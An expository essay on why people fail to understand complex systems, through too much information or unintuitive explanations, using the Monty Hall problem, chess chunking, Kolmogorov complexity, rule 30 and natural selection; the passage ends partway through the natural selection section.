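# Limits on Human Understanding of Complex Systems: Too Much Information and Unintuitive Explanations

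## What it means to understand a complex system

Philosophers of science and psychologists have done most of the research on what people can and cannot explain about the world, and why. Their examples range from household devices to quantum mechanics. People can fail to understand something because there is more information than they can take in, or because the correct explanation is short but they misread it or refuse to believe it. These are two of several reasons, and they are easy to confuse.

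A city's telephone directory is hard to understand as a whole because it contains so much information. Anyone can follow a single entry, but nobody can hold the whole book in mind. The Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a television game show, contains very little information, but its answer is so unintuitive that people get it wrong, including many professional mathematicians.

### The Monty Hall problem

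A contestant picks one of three closed doors, say door 1. One door hides a car and the other two hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens a different door, say door 3, shows a goat, and asks whether the contestant would like to switch to door 2. Switching doubles the chance of winning, from one in three to two in three, but most people answer that it makes no difference, since two doors remain and the car could be behind either.

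The proof needs the rules in full, and *Monty Hall Dilemma Revisited* lists them. The car is equally likely to be behind each door. The host always opens a door that the contestant did not pick and that hides a goat, and chooses at random when two such doors are available. Suppose the contestant has picked door 1. There are three cases, each with probability one third:

- The car is behind door 1. The host opens either of the other doors, and changing loses.
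- The car is behind door 2. The host has to open door 3, and changing wins.
- The car is behind door 3. The host has to open door 2, and changing wins.

So changing wins in two cases out of three.

The columnist Marilyn vos Savant gave this answer in *Parade* magazine in September 1990. *Behind Monty Hall's Doors* (Tierney, 1991) reported her estimate that she received 10,000 letters in response. The great majority told her she was wrong, and close to 1,000 were signed by people with PhDs. Robert Sachs, a professor of mathematics at George Mason University, wrote that once the host has shown a losing door, each remaining door has probability 1/2, and asked her to confess her error. He later wrote again to take it back. Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians of the twentieth century, also got it wrong at first. In *Erdos, Cars and Goats, and Bayes' Theorem*, his friend Andrew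 Vazsonyi recalled telling him that the answer was to switch. According to Scientific American's *See Why Everyone Gets the Monty Hall Puzzle Wrong*, Erdős grew flustered and demanded a reason, but Vazsonyi couldn't give a commonsense one.

All of these people could follow a three-line proof, so the amount of information was not the obstacle. A larger version of the game, which statistics teachers often use, also suggests this. It has 100 doors, with a car behind one and goats behind the other 99. The contestant picks one door, and the host opens 98 of the others, revealing a goat behind each. The door the host skipped now looks like a much better bet than the contestant's original guess, so the answer is easier to see even though the game has more than thirty times as many doors.

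### Systems, explanations and levels

At one extreme, a telephone directory contains plenty to remember but almost nothing to explain, because its entries are independent of one another. If one subscriber's number changes, every other entry stays correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) uses the 589th name in the 1971 Dallas phone book as its example of a fact that nobody naturally wants to know.

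A complex system has many parts that affect one another, so the behaviour of the whole depends on how the parts interact. Living cells, economies and the climate are examples. Explaining such a system means identifying what its behaviour depends on. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, adopts the view that explanations answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. For example, someone who can explain why a car stopped can also say what would have kept it moving.

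Explanations also differ in their level of description, meaning what they count as the parts. One can explain how a car stops by describing its brakes, its brake lines and pads, or the materials in the pads. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, give several explanations for a person pushing open a door, including a wish to use something in the room, the coordination of hand and eye, the chemistry at the junctions between nerve cells, and the physics that makes a hand push against a door instead of passing into it. All of these can be true at once, but they differ enormously in how much a person has to keep track of, so a system can be easy to understand at one level and practically impossible to understand at another.

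Understanding a system means having an explanation of it and being able to use that explanation to say why the system behaves as it does and what would happen if someone changed it. This definition follows Ylikoski, who treats understanding as an ability that comes in degrees. The more what-if questions a person can answer, and the more varied they are, the deeper the understanding. A good mechanic, for example, can make sense of an engine she has never seen before. Some philosophers object that ordinary knowledge also requires abilities, so understanding doesn't need its own psychological account. They may be right, but the test of understanding would still be whether a person can explain the system's behavior and say how changes would affect it.

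### Data, prediction and the feeling of understanding

In ordinary speech, "understanding" can refer to several things that fail this test, including having all the data. A complete list of a system's parts may contain the answer to every what-if question, but someone who has the list may still be unable to answer any of them.

Prediction comes closer to understanding, but Shiffrin and his co-authors argue that accurate prediction does not guarantee it. In their example from the 1690s, someone asked Isaac Newton which of three outcomes with dice was the most probable. Newton calculated the right answer but gave a wrong verbal explanation, which would have produced wrong answers to slight variants of the problem. Ylikoski counts prediction as one way of demonstrating understanding, though never as the whole of it. The two positions are close once we distinguish between kinds of prediction.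 Ice cream sales forecast drownings quite well from month to month because both rise in hot weather, but those forecasts would fail if someone banned ice cream. The monthly forecasts can rely on the correlation alone, while predicting what happens after a change like the ban requires an explanation.

The philosopher Henk de Regt has argued that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual understanding. Conspiracy theories give some people a rich sense of understanding, while an accurate explanation may not produce that feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits de Regt's distinction between the feeling and actual understanding with reviving philosophical work on the topic.

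In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested how badly the feeling of understanding can mislead. Gaviria and Corredor describe the procedure in *Understanding, fast and shallow* (2024). Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood how 48 items work, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of these items, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Along the way, they rated their original understanding again.

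The ratings fell, and many participants were surprised at how little they could say about things they had used all their lives. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. Later researchers estimated a moderate effect of about half a standard deviation, and others have found it in children and in experts. The illusion is more specific than ordinary overconfidence, since people judged their knowledge of facts (national capitals), stories (film plots) and procedures (how to cook pasta) much more accurately than their knowledge of mechanisms.

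Keil's account of the causes helps to explain why people overestimate their understanding of mechanisms in particular. When a device is in view, people can see how its parts connect, and they mistake this for knowledge they hold in memory. Learning what one component does gives them a feeling of insight, which they take for knowledge of how that component works internally. Most people have little idea what a complete explanation would include, so they cannot easily check their own against one. They also seldom explain anything in detail, so they have few past failures to learn from. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* describes another source of confusion, the ambiguity of the question "How does this work?" A person who asks this about a wireless speaker usually wants to know which button to press, and can then mistake knowing that for knowing about short-range radio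 waves.

The experiments are limited because they mainly measure how well people think they understand something. Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining one phenomenon also exposes the illusion of understanding an unrelated one, so the drop in ratings probably reflects a general loss of confidence as well as the discovery of a particular gap. The illusion also does not seem to result simply from an overloaded mind. Gaviria and Corredor had students rate their understanding of events in their country's history, some while doing demanding memory tasks, and the extra load had no direct effect on the size of the illusion. Students who did worse on the memory tasks did show a larger illusion, but that result came from an exploratory analysis. These findings do not make the feeling of understanding a reliable guide. Keil suggests that its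 everyday function is to signal when to stop looking for more information, which it can do usefully without being accurate.

### Two limits

Defining understanding as an ability lets us define the two failures described at the start more exactly. The *quantity limit* is a failure to understand something because it involves more information than a person can take in or hold together, even though each piece is easy. The *intuition limit* is a failure to understand or believe a correct explanation because it conflicts with what people expect, even though it is short enough to state. The Monty Hall problem is a clear example of the intuition limit. A more consequential example is natural selection, which takes a few sentences to state but which many people misunderstand.

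Too much information and unintuitive explanations can limit understanding at the same time, and the illusion of explanatory depth can hide either problem. A person who feels that she understands the climate has no reason to check whether it has too many interacting parts for her to follow, or whether she has unknowingly replaced an unintuitive principle with a more comfortable one.

### Representing something and picturing it

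A distinction from the philosophy of science helps narrow the broad term "intuition". In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) separate *representational access*, the ability to produce an accurate theory or description of some part of the world, from *imaginative understanding*, an intuitive grasp of a theory one already has.

It isn't clear that anyone can picture a tesseract, or four-dimensional cube, the way everyone can picture a box, but its corners are easy to count. Each corner of a square with sides of length 1 has two coordinates, each 0 or 1, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 corners. Each corner of a cube has three coordinates, which gives 8 corners, and each corner of a tesseract has four, which gives 16. An edge joins two corners that differ in exactly one coordinate, so four edges meet at every corner of a tesseract. Multiplying 16 corners by four edges gives 64, but this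 counts every edge twice, once from each end, so there are 32 edges. The same method gives 12 edges for a cube, which anyone can check against a box.

A mathematician who can do this, and can say what would change in five dimensions, understands the tesseract in the sense defined above, even though she cannot picture it. Boudry and colleagues make the same point about curved space-time. Physicists describe it accurately enough for satellite navigation to depend on their description, but they cannot imagine it as easily as an apple falling from a tree. So a lack of imaginative understanding is an intuition limit only when the missing picture, or a wrong one in its place, stops people from using or believing the correct theory.

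A person can also understand a theory without understanding the system it describes. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, point out that someone can fully and correctly grasp Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the sun circles the earth, and still be quite wrong about the solar system. They dispute the claim that human minds suffer from *cognitive closure*, meaning that there are things whose true theory we can never reach, even in principle. They argue that bafflement is weak evidence for cognitive closure, because people might have the true theory and still be baffled by it.

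### Grasping an explanation and accepting it

To accept an explanation is to believe that it is true. People often accept explanations they do not understand, and they are often right to. Someone who hears from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides now knows the cause, but may have no idea how the moon's pull could raise the sea. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, holds that understanding requires grasping a correct explanation as well as possessing it. On his account, grasping an explanation depends on being able to recognise instances of the properties it mentions. People can also understand an explanation without accepting it. A student who rejects natural selection, for example, may still apply it correctly in an exam.

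The Monty Hall problem shows how wide the gap can be between knowing that an answer is right and understanding why. In July 1991, Monty Hall, who had hosted the game show for decades, played the game with Tierney at his dining table. Tierney won four cars in ten rounds of keeping his first door and eight in ten rounds of switching. Tens of thousands of students ran similar trials at vos Savant's suggestion. Such results are a good reason to accept her answer that switching is better, but they don't explain why it is true.

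Hall then reread the column and noticed that its wording did not require the host to offer a switch. He began to offer one only when the first choice was correct, so switching always lost, and he won the next eight rounds. The rule "always switch" does not help a player here, but a player who understands why switching works will ask whether the host has to open a door every time. Vos Savant's critics had not understood the problem well enough to raise this objection. She said she would not have minded it, because it would have meant "they really understood the problem".

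Even people who give the right answer to the Monty Hall problem may have the wrong reason for it. Fallis and Lewis criticise the shortcut arguments that many mathematicians and philosophers use to defend switching. In one common shortcut, door 1 started with a one-third chance of hiding the car and the host was bound to show a goat anyway, so door 1 keeps its third and door 2 gets the rest. Fallis and Lewis object that such arguments leave out some of the evidence, because they don't consider how likely the host was to open door 3 under each hypothesis. If the car is behind door 1, he opens door 3 half the time. If it is behind door 2, he always does, and if it is behind door 3, he never does. Multiplying each of these probabilities by one third gives 1/6, 1/3 and 0, so the car is twice as likely to be behind door 2 as door 1.

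If the host always opens the higher-numbered door when he has a choice, he opens door 3 whether the car is behind door 1 or door 2. A contestant who sees door 3 open then has an even chance of winning by staying or by switching. The shortcut still gives two thirds, which is wrong here, much as Newton's explanation would have been wrong for a slightly different game of dice.

### Trained neural networks

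A trained neural network is an unusual complex system because people built it and can read every part of it. It is a computer program made of many simple units, usually in layers. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each one by a stored number (a *weight*), adds up the results, applies a simple fixed rule and passes the outcome on. The weights determine what the program does, and they come from training rather than from a programmer. The program starts with arbitrary weights and produces an output for an example in the data. An automatic procedure then measures the error and slightly adjusts each weight in the direction that would reduce it, and the process repeats for an enormous number of examples. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are networks of this kind. GPT-3, which Shiffrin and colleagues describe as early and small, has about 175 billion weights,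 and a person reading one every second would need some 5,500 years to read them all. Unlike the entries in the telephone directory, the weights work together, and changing one may alter what the others contribute. Shiffrin and colleagues conclude that understanding the basis of such a program's output is "essentially impossible", even for programmers who understand the learning rule. The number of weights alone cannot establish that, since a system with a vast number of parts may have a short explanation at a higher level of description. Whether a trained network has such an explanation, and whether people would believe it if they saw it, are separate questions.

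## When there is too much information to take in

Nobody could read all the weights of a large trained network in a lifetime, or list all the molecules in a balloon, yet people understand balloons quite well. Whether a system contains too much information to understand depends partly on how much a person can take in and keep in mind, and partly on how much someone can shorten its description and still use it to answer questions about the system.

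### Ten bits per second

Researchers measure information in bits. Picking one of two equally likely possibilities takes one bit, picking one of four takes two, and picking one of eight takes three. In general, picking one of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂ N bits.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that people take in and act on information at about 10 bits per second. For each task, they count the outcomes a person could have produced, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task (such as how hard a typist strikes a key). They then convert that count to bits and divide by the time taken. An expert typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. The same typist is much slower when the characters are random.

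Zheng and Meister also looked at feats in which people perceive first and move later, because slow fingers might explain the typist's rate. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and one record holder inspected it for 5.5 seconds, a rate of 65 / 5.5 = 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion who recalled 1,467 binary digits after five minutes of study took them in at about 5 bits per second, and another who memorised a shuffled deck of cards in under 13 seconds reached about 18 bits per second. The light-sensitive cone cells of a single eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, almost all of which the brain discards.

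Stories of photographic memory do not change the estimate much. One artist paints detailed cityscapes after a helicopter ride. If he correctly remembered the styles of 1,000 buildings from a 45-minute flight, with 1,000 possible styles for each, he would have taken in about 10 bits per building. That is about 10,000 bits in 2,700 seconds, or about 4 bits per second.

Ten bits per second is only a rough average. Zheng and Meister's table gives 28 to 45 bits per second for reading English and 30 to 50 for recognising objects, and *Vision* (2025) cites observations from the 1950s that put visual recognition at about 40. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (Zimmer, 2024) that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip, and that including them would make the rate vastly higher. He did find the argument convincing for conscious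 tasks. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that the measurements all come from people acting through ordinary bodies, and count only choices that change the outcome of a task. The brain might contain a faster internal stream of plans or meanings, but its speed is still unknown.

Zheng and Meister doubt that unconscious learning adds much information. In their example, growing up surrounded by vertical stripes changed the wiring of kittens' visual cortex. The kittens saw edges with orientations in a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and learning this perfectly adds log₂(180/40), or about two bits.

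### Reading a trillion weights

These disputes matter little for very large systems. Suppose a trained network has a trillion weights of eight bits each, or 8 × 10¹² bits in total. A person reading them at 10 bits per second would need 8 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 25,000 years without sleep. At 45 bits per second, the highest rate in Zheng and Meister's table for reading English, she would still need more than 5,000 years.

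Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who absorbed 10 bits per second day and night for 100 years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. The trillion weights take up 1,000 gigabytes.

Even someone who read all the weights would still have to relate them to one another, and people can hold very few things in mind at once.

### How much people can hold in mind

People can usually repeat back about seven items from a list they have just heard. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, argued that this limit applies to the number of items and hardly at all to the number of bits of information. In one experiment he describes, people recalled about nine binary digits, which carry one bit each. They still recalled about five items when the items were words from a list of 1,000, which carry about 10 bits each, so the five words held more than five times as much information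 as the nine digits.

Miller used the word *chunk* for a group of items that memory handles as one because it is familiar. People can therefore remember more by packing more into each chunk. Almost no one can repeat the 18 digits 101000100111001110 after hearing them once. Split into threes, they become 101 000 100 111 001 110, and reading each group as a binary number gives 5 0 4 7 1 6, which is easy to remember. The psychologist Sidney Smith practised tricks of this kind until he could repeat about 40 binary digits without error. Volunteers who had studied them for only five or ten minutes improved much less, because the translation has to be almost automatic. Otherwise a person misses the next group while still translating the last one.

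Hidden grouping of this kind makes the underlying limit hard to measure. In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), the psychologist Nelson Cowan collected results from conditions in which people could not rehearse items or combine them into larger chunks. He concluded that the central memory store holds only about four chunks. His later *The Magical Mystery Four* gives a range of three to five for young adults.

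### What a chess master sees

The best-known evidence for chunking comes from chess. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed a master, a strong amateur and a beginner positions of about 25 pieces from the middle of real games. The players saw each position for five seconds, then tried to rebuild it on an empty board. On average the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four.

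The master's advantage disappeared when Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, so he did not simply have a better memory. All three players did worse with random positions than the beginner had done with real ones. Chase and Simon concluded that a master recognises familiar groups, such as pieces that defend one another, and remembers each group as one chunk. If a player recalls 20 pieces and has room for five chunks, each chunk must contain about four pieces.

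Chase and Simon timed the players as they placed pieces, to find where one chunk ended and the next began. Players placed pieces in quick bursts with pauses in between, and the researchers treated a pause of two seconds or more as the start of a new chunk. The timing was similar when players copied a board in plain view, glancing back at it as needed.

Three players is a very small sample, but later researchers have mostly strengthened the explanation while correcting the numbers. *Chunks in expert memory* found that players usually recalled no more than three chunks, and that a master's chunk could contain up to 15 pieces. Experts also have a slight advantage even with random positions. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo*, a review of 45 studies found the same in other fields, including music and computer programming. Random arrangements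 contain a few small familiar groups by chance, and experts appear to notice them.

So chunking eases the limit on how much information people can take in, but learning the chunks takes years of practice. By the usual estimate, a chess master has stored about 50,000 of them, and they are of little use on a board without the familiar patterns.

### Relating several things at once

Remembering the parts of a system is easier than seeing how they depend on one another. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), the psychologist Graeme Halford and his colleagues tested how many variables people can relate at once. Their 30 participants were academics and graduate students experienced with the kind of graph in the test. Each problem showed invented data as a set of bars and gave an incomplete description in words for the participant to finish.

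In one example, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and more strongly for chocolate cakes than for carrot cakes. This is a two-way interaction, because the effect of freshness depends on flavour. If icing a cake changes how much flavour matters to the preference for freshness, the interaction is three-way, and a person has to keep all three variables in mind to describe it. The researchers kept the amount of reading about equal, for example by comparing one three-way interaction with a pair of two-way interactions that used the same number of bars.

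Participants were significantly slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones, and with five-way interactions they did no better than guessing. "Everything fell apart and I had to go back," one of them said of the four-way problems, according to the University of Queensland (2005). Halford warned that people who are overloaded like this at work may simplify the task and fail to take everything into account. Having too much to take in can therefore lead to a wrong answer as well as to no answer.

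Halford also said that people would be unable to understand a five-dimensional world, but the experiment doesn't support this. The method of counting a tesseract's corners one coordinate at a time works just as well in five dimensions. Halford's problems were hard because he and his colleagues deliberately chose ones that are hard to divide into smaller steps. Many systems can be divided this way, and some can be described with far fewer variables than they have parts.

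### Why a gas is easy to understand

A system is *compressible* if someone can describe it much more briefly than by listing every part or event. A litre of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. An exact list would need at least six numbers for each molecule, three for its position and three for its velocity. Reading the list at one number a second would take hundreds of thousands of times the age of the universe.

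For most purposes, a few numbers will do. They obey the gas law

PV = NkT,

where P is the pressure, V the volume, N the number of molecules, T the temperature measured from absolute zero, and k a constant. If someone seals the air in a rigid bottle and doubles its absolute temperature, the pressure doubles.

The explanation is short too. Pressure comes from molecules hitting the walls. If every molecule moved twice as fast, each would hit the walls twice as often and push twice as hard each time, so the pressure would be four times as high. Absolute temperature is proportional to the average of the squared speed, so it would also be four times as high. Anyone who follows this can say what would happen if half the molecules escaped, which is a what-if question that tests understanding.

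The huge number of molecules makes the pressure of a gas steady. Single impacts vary a great deal, but when N independent impacts add up, the typical variation as a fraction of the total shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. For a litre of air, this fraction is less than one part in a hundred billion. A bottle with only ten molecules would have no steady pressure, and anyone who wanted to know the force on its walls would have to follow each molecule.

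The pressure and temperature of a bottle of gas leave out almost everything about the molecules, including their positions. An engineer's questions don't depend on those details, but pressure and temperature would be useless to someone who wanted to track one molecule across the bottle. Whether a gas can be summarized in a few numbers therefore depends on what one wants to know about it.

### The shortest exact description

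Mathematicians also have a measure for descriptions that leave nothing out. It applies to strings of bits, which can represent numbers, text, computer programs and colour pictures, as the mathematician Gregory Chaitin points out in *Meta Math! The Quest for Omega*.

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints x and then stops. Switching to another programming language adds at most the length of a translator that lets programs in the old language run in the new one.

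A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, since a short program can print it. The first million binary digits of π look patternless, but they also have very low complexity, since a short program can calculate them. A record of a million coin tosses is almost certain to be incompressible, because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than ten bits shorter than that. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

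No program can calculate K(x) for every string. Suppose one did, and that it was 100,000 bits long. Someone could then write a larger program that uses it to go through all strings in order, calculate the complexity of each, and print the first one whose complexity is more than a million bits. The extra instructions would take perhaps a few thousand bits, so the whole program would be far shorter than a million bits. But it would print a string that, by definition, no program of a million bits or fewer can print. This contradiction shows that the first program cannot exist.

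Running every short program does not solve the problem, because some programs run forever and no general method can identify them all. It is still possible to find upper limits on complexity. If a 500-bit program prints a string, the string's complexity is at most 500 bits, but it is difficult to show that no shorter program would print it.

Chaitin turned this into a theorem about proof. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules whose proofs a computer can check. For any formal system that proves nothing false, there is some length L such that the system can never prove that any particular string has complexity greater than L.

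The proof resembles the argument above. It uses a program that goes through all possible proofs in order until it finds one whose conclusion is "K(x) is greater than L" for some string x, and then prints x. The program's axioms, rules and search instructions take a fixed number of bits, c, and the number L takes about log₂ L more. When L is large enough, c + log₂ L is less than L, so the program is shorter than L bits. If the search succeeded, this program would print a string whose complexity the system had proved to be greater than L. The system would then have proved something false, so the search never succeeds.

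All but finitely many strings have complexity greater than L, but the system cannot prove this of any specific string. It can prove by counting that most long strings are incompressible, but it cannot prove that any specific long string is. Stronger axioms may raise L, but no set of axioms removes it.

It is therefore hard to establish that a large system has no short description, a claim people have made about trained neural networks. Above a certain length, the best evidence is that people have searched for a shorter description and failed. Kolmogorov complexity also measures only a program's length, so even a short program may not help a person much if it takes too long to run or is too hard to follow.

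### Running rule 30

In 1981, the physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram used a computer to run every rule of a certain simple type. He expected simple rules to produce simple behaviour, as he recalls in *Can AI Solve Science?*, and was surprised by one he calls rule 30. It works on a row of cells, each either black (1) or white (0). To produce the next row, look at the three cells above each new cell (above and to the left, directly above, and above and to the right) and consult this table:

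| Three cells above | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom line, read as a binary number, is 30. Starting from a single black cell, with white cells on both sides, the first five steps are:

```
Step 0        1
Step 1       111
Step 2      11001
Step 3     1101111
Step 4    110010001
Step 5   11011110111
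```

In step 2, for example, the middle cell has 111 above it, so it is 0. The rightmost cell has 100 above it, counting the white cells outside, so it is 1.

The middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 and continues without any obvious pattern. A process is *computationally irreducible* if nobody can find its outcome faster than by running it step by step. Wolfram argues that such processes are common because a system computes its own behaviour, and anyone who predicts it has to compute as well. Under his Principle of Computational Equivalence, the predictor's computations are no more sophisticated than the system's, so the predictor cannot expect to find the outcome sooner. The principle is not a theorem, and as with Kolmogorov complexity, failing to find a shortcut does not prove that there isn't one.

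Wolfram adds that irreducible systems always contain "pockets" of reducibility, which are aspects that can be worked out with limited effort. Rule 30 has one along its left edge. The first cell in each new row always has 001 above it, so it is always 1. From step 2 onwards, the second cell has 011 above it, which also gives 1, and the third has 111 or 110 above it, which both give 0. From step 3 onwards, the fourth cell has 100 or 101 above it. Since 100 gives 1 and 101 gives 0, the fourth cell changes at every step, and it is 0 at even-numbered steps and 1 at odd ones. We therefore know that the row at step 1,000,000 begins 1100 without working through the earlier rows, although this pattern doesn't tell us the row's middle cell.

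Wolfram also tested whether a neural network could find shortcuts. He trained one with about 800,000 adjustable numbers on 32 million examples of a similar system, then asked it to continue patterns it had not seen. It was usually right where the behaviour was simple and only roughly right where it was complicated. The network was tiny by current standards, so a larger one might find regularities that this one missed. But if some of the behaviour is irreducible, a larger network could predict that part correctly only by doing as much computation as running the rule itself takes.

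Rule 30 also shows how explaining a process differs from predicting it. A person who knows the table can explain why any cell in the diagram is black by tracing it back, row by row. Given enough time, she can also work out what would happen if the first row were different, but she has no faster way to learn the result than running the rule. It is also common to be able to predict something without being able to explain it. The neuroscientist Mark Humphries, in The Transmitter's *The limits of neuroscience*, argues that the ability to predict has far outstripped the ability to understand, and cites computers that recognize faces and generate language as examples. He thinks neuroscientists may one day repair faults in the brain by predicting the effects of treatment, without completely understanding the brain.

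Irreducibility leaves some questions unanswered, such as why the middle column looks random. The table determines every cell in it, but following the table correctly for a million steps does not explain the apparent randomness. To explain it, one would need to find another regularity like the one at the left edge.

### Nearly independent parts

Most systems people want to understand are less uniform than a gas and easier to predict than the middle column of rule 30. Herbert Simon, who later worked with Chase on the chess experiments, argued in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that many of them are nearly decomposable, meaning that they consist of parts whose components interact strongly with one another but only weakly with those of other parts.

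His example is a building with well-insulated outer walls. The insulation between rooms is fairly good, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose every cubicle starts at a different temperature. Within hours, the cubicles in each room reach about the same temperature, but the rooms take several days to even out. Someone who wants to know what happens in one room this morning can therefore ignore the rest of the building. To follow the whole building over a week, she needs only the average temperature of each room.

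Dividing a system into groups saves a great deal of work, because once a person understands a group, she can treat it as a single chunk. A system of 1,000 parts that all affect one another has 499,500 pairs to consider. If the parts form 100 groups of ten, there are 45 pairs inside each group, or 4,500 altogether, and 4,950 pairs of groups. That makes 9,450 pairs, and nobody has to think about them all at the same time.

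Simon used a story about two watchmakers to explain why he expected this structure to be common. Each makes watches of 1,000 parts, and an unfinished assembly falls apart whenever its maker puts it down to answer the telephone. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. Tempus adds all 1,000 parts one after another. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time either of them adds a part, Hora finishes a ten-part unit about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), while Tempus finishes a watch about once in 23,000 attempts. Simon calculated that Tempus would need about 4,000 times as long per watch. By analogy, complex things that arise step by step should more often be made of stable units.

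The argument covers only systems that came about in this way. Simon also recognised that it might partly reflect what people can notice. If there are important complex systems without such a structure, he wrote, they may largely escape our observation and understanding, because following them would take more memory and calculation than we can manage.

### Writing, computers and teams

The limits described so far are mostly those of one person working without tools. Few people can multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads, but almost anyone can do it on paper, since the page holds the intermediate results and each step needs only a few digits. Boudry and colleagues describe writing as a vast expansion of the brain's storage, and give the climate as an example of something no scientist could model without mathematics and computers as well. With a computer model, a scientist can change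 the amount of carbon dioxide and see how the simulated climate responds.

A computer can read a trillion weights quickly, but the person using it still takes in its results at human speed. The computer helps her understand the network only if it produces something much shorter than the weights, such as a summary that answers her question or a part of the network she can study separately.

Other people can also help by each understanding a different part. Boudry and his co-authors think that probably no single scientist understands all the details behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists detected with an enormous accelerator, but they say the scientific community understands it collectively. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this distributed comprehension. He thinks the idea that only individuals can understand things is a prejudice that comes from admiring the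 lone genius.

If understanding is the ability to use an explanation, there is a good case that a group can have it. A team of physicists can say why their detector gave a certain reading and what would have happened with a different magnet, even if it takes five of them to answer. A library containing the same explanations could not apply them to a new case. But Strevens requires a person to grasp an explanation, and grasping seems to be something that happens in one mind. Each physicist grasps a piece of the explanation and accepts the rest on trust. Mathematicians are in a similar position when they rely on proofs too long for one person to check.

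How well a group can do this depends on the system. If 25,000 people divided up the trillion weights and finished reading them in a year, each would have read 40 million. If each then gave a one-minute talk, hearing them all would take more than 400 hours. At the 13 bits per second that Zheng and Meister give for following speech, each talk would convey fewer than 800 bits, about 1/400,000 of what the speaker had read.

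That might be enough if her 40 million weights formed a nearly independent part with a simple function. If their effect depended on weights that thousands of other people had read, she would have little to report, however carefully she had read her share. A smaller team can have the same problem. Five specialists may each understand one variable perfectly, but if the system's behaviour depends on a five-way interaction among the variables, someone still has to work out that interaction.

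## Natural selection, a short explanation that is widely misread

The theory of natural selection explains how living things came to be so well suited to their surroundings. It fits in a paragraph, and one person can hold all of it in mind. Yet many people who studied it at school come away with a different theory and believe it is Darwin's.

### Three premises

Charles Darwin published the theory in *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. It needs three premises:

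- The members of a species differ from one another (variation).
- Offspring tend to share their parents' differences (inheritance).
- Some of these differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves (differential reproduction).

Variants that leave more offspring therefore become more common. *Qualitative differences between naïve and scientific theories of evolution* (Shtulman, 2006) points out that Darwin also relied on the fact that organisms often produce more offspring than their surroundings can support. Many offspring die before they can breed as a result, and a small difference between them can affect which ones die.

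The conclusion follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a population contains two types, A and B, and offspring are always the same type as their parent. On average, each A leaves m offspring that survive to breed, and each B leaves n. Each generation, the number of As is multiplied by m and the number of Bs by n, so the ratio of As to Bs is multiplied by m/n. If m is larger than n, the As' share grows, even if the whole population is shrinking. Without variation, there would be only one type. Without inheritance, the As' offspring would be no more likely to be As than the Bs' offspring. If m and n were equal, only chance would change the ratio.

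Even a tiny advantage has a large effect in the end. Suppose one individual in 1,000 is an A, and As leave 1% more offspring than Bs. The odds start at 1/999, and each generation multiplies them by 1.01. For As to make up 999 in every 1,000, the odds have to reach 999, which is 999² (about 998,000) times where they started. The number of generations this takes is

ln(998,001) / ln(1.01) ≈ 1,388.

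| Generation | 0 | 232 | 473 | 694 | 915 | 1,156 | 1,388 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of As | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |

An observer would notice almost nothing for the first 200 generations. The whole change takes about 1,400 years in a plant that breeds once a year and less than three weeks in bacteria that divide every 20 minutes.

The example assumes a population so large that luck hardly matters. A single new mutant with a 1% advantage would have only about a one in fifty chance of spreading rather than dying out. In species with two parents, the speed of the spread also depends on how the two copies of a gene combine. Neither complication changes the principle. Complex organs such as eyes require many replacements of this kind, each building on the ones before.

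### Purpose, essence and need

No step in that calculation refers to a goal, but people find it natural to explain living things by their purposes. A common example is the idea that giraffes evolved long necks because they needed to reach high leaves. *Young Children Can Be Taught Basic Natural Selection Using a Picture-Storybook Intervention* (Kelemen, Emmons and colleagues, 2014) points out that the function of a long neck does matter. People misunderstand how it matters. Reaching high leaves explains long necks only because, among the ancestors of giraffes, those with longer necks left more offspring.

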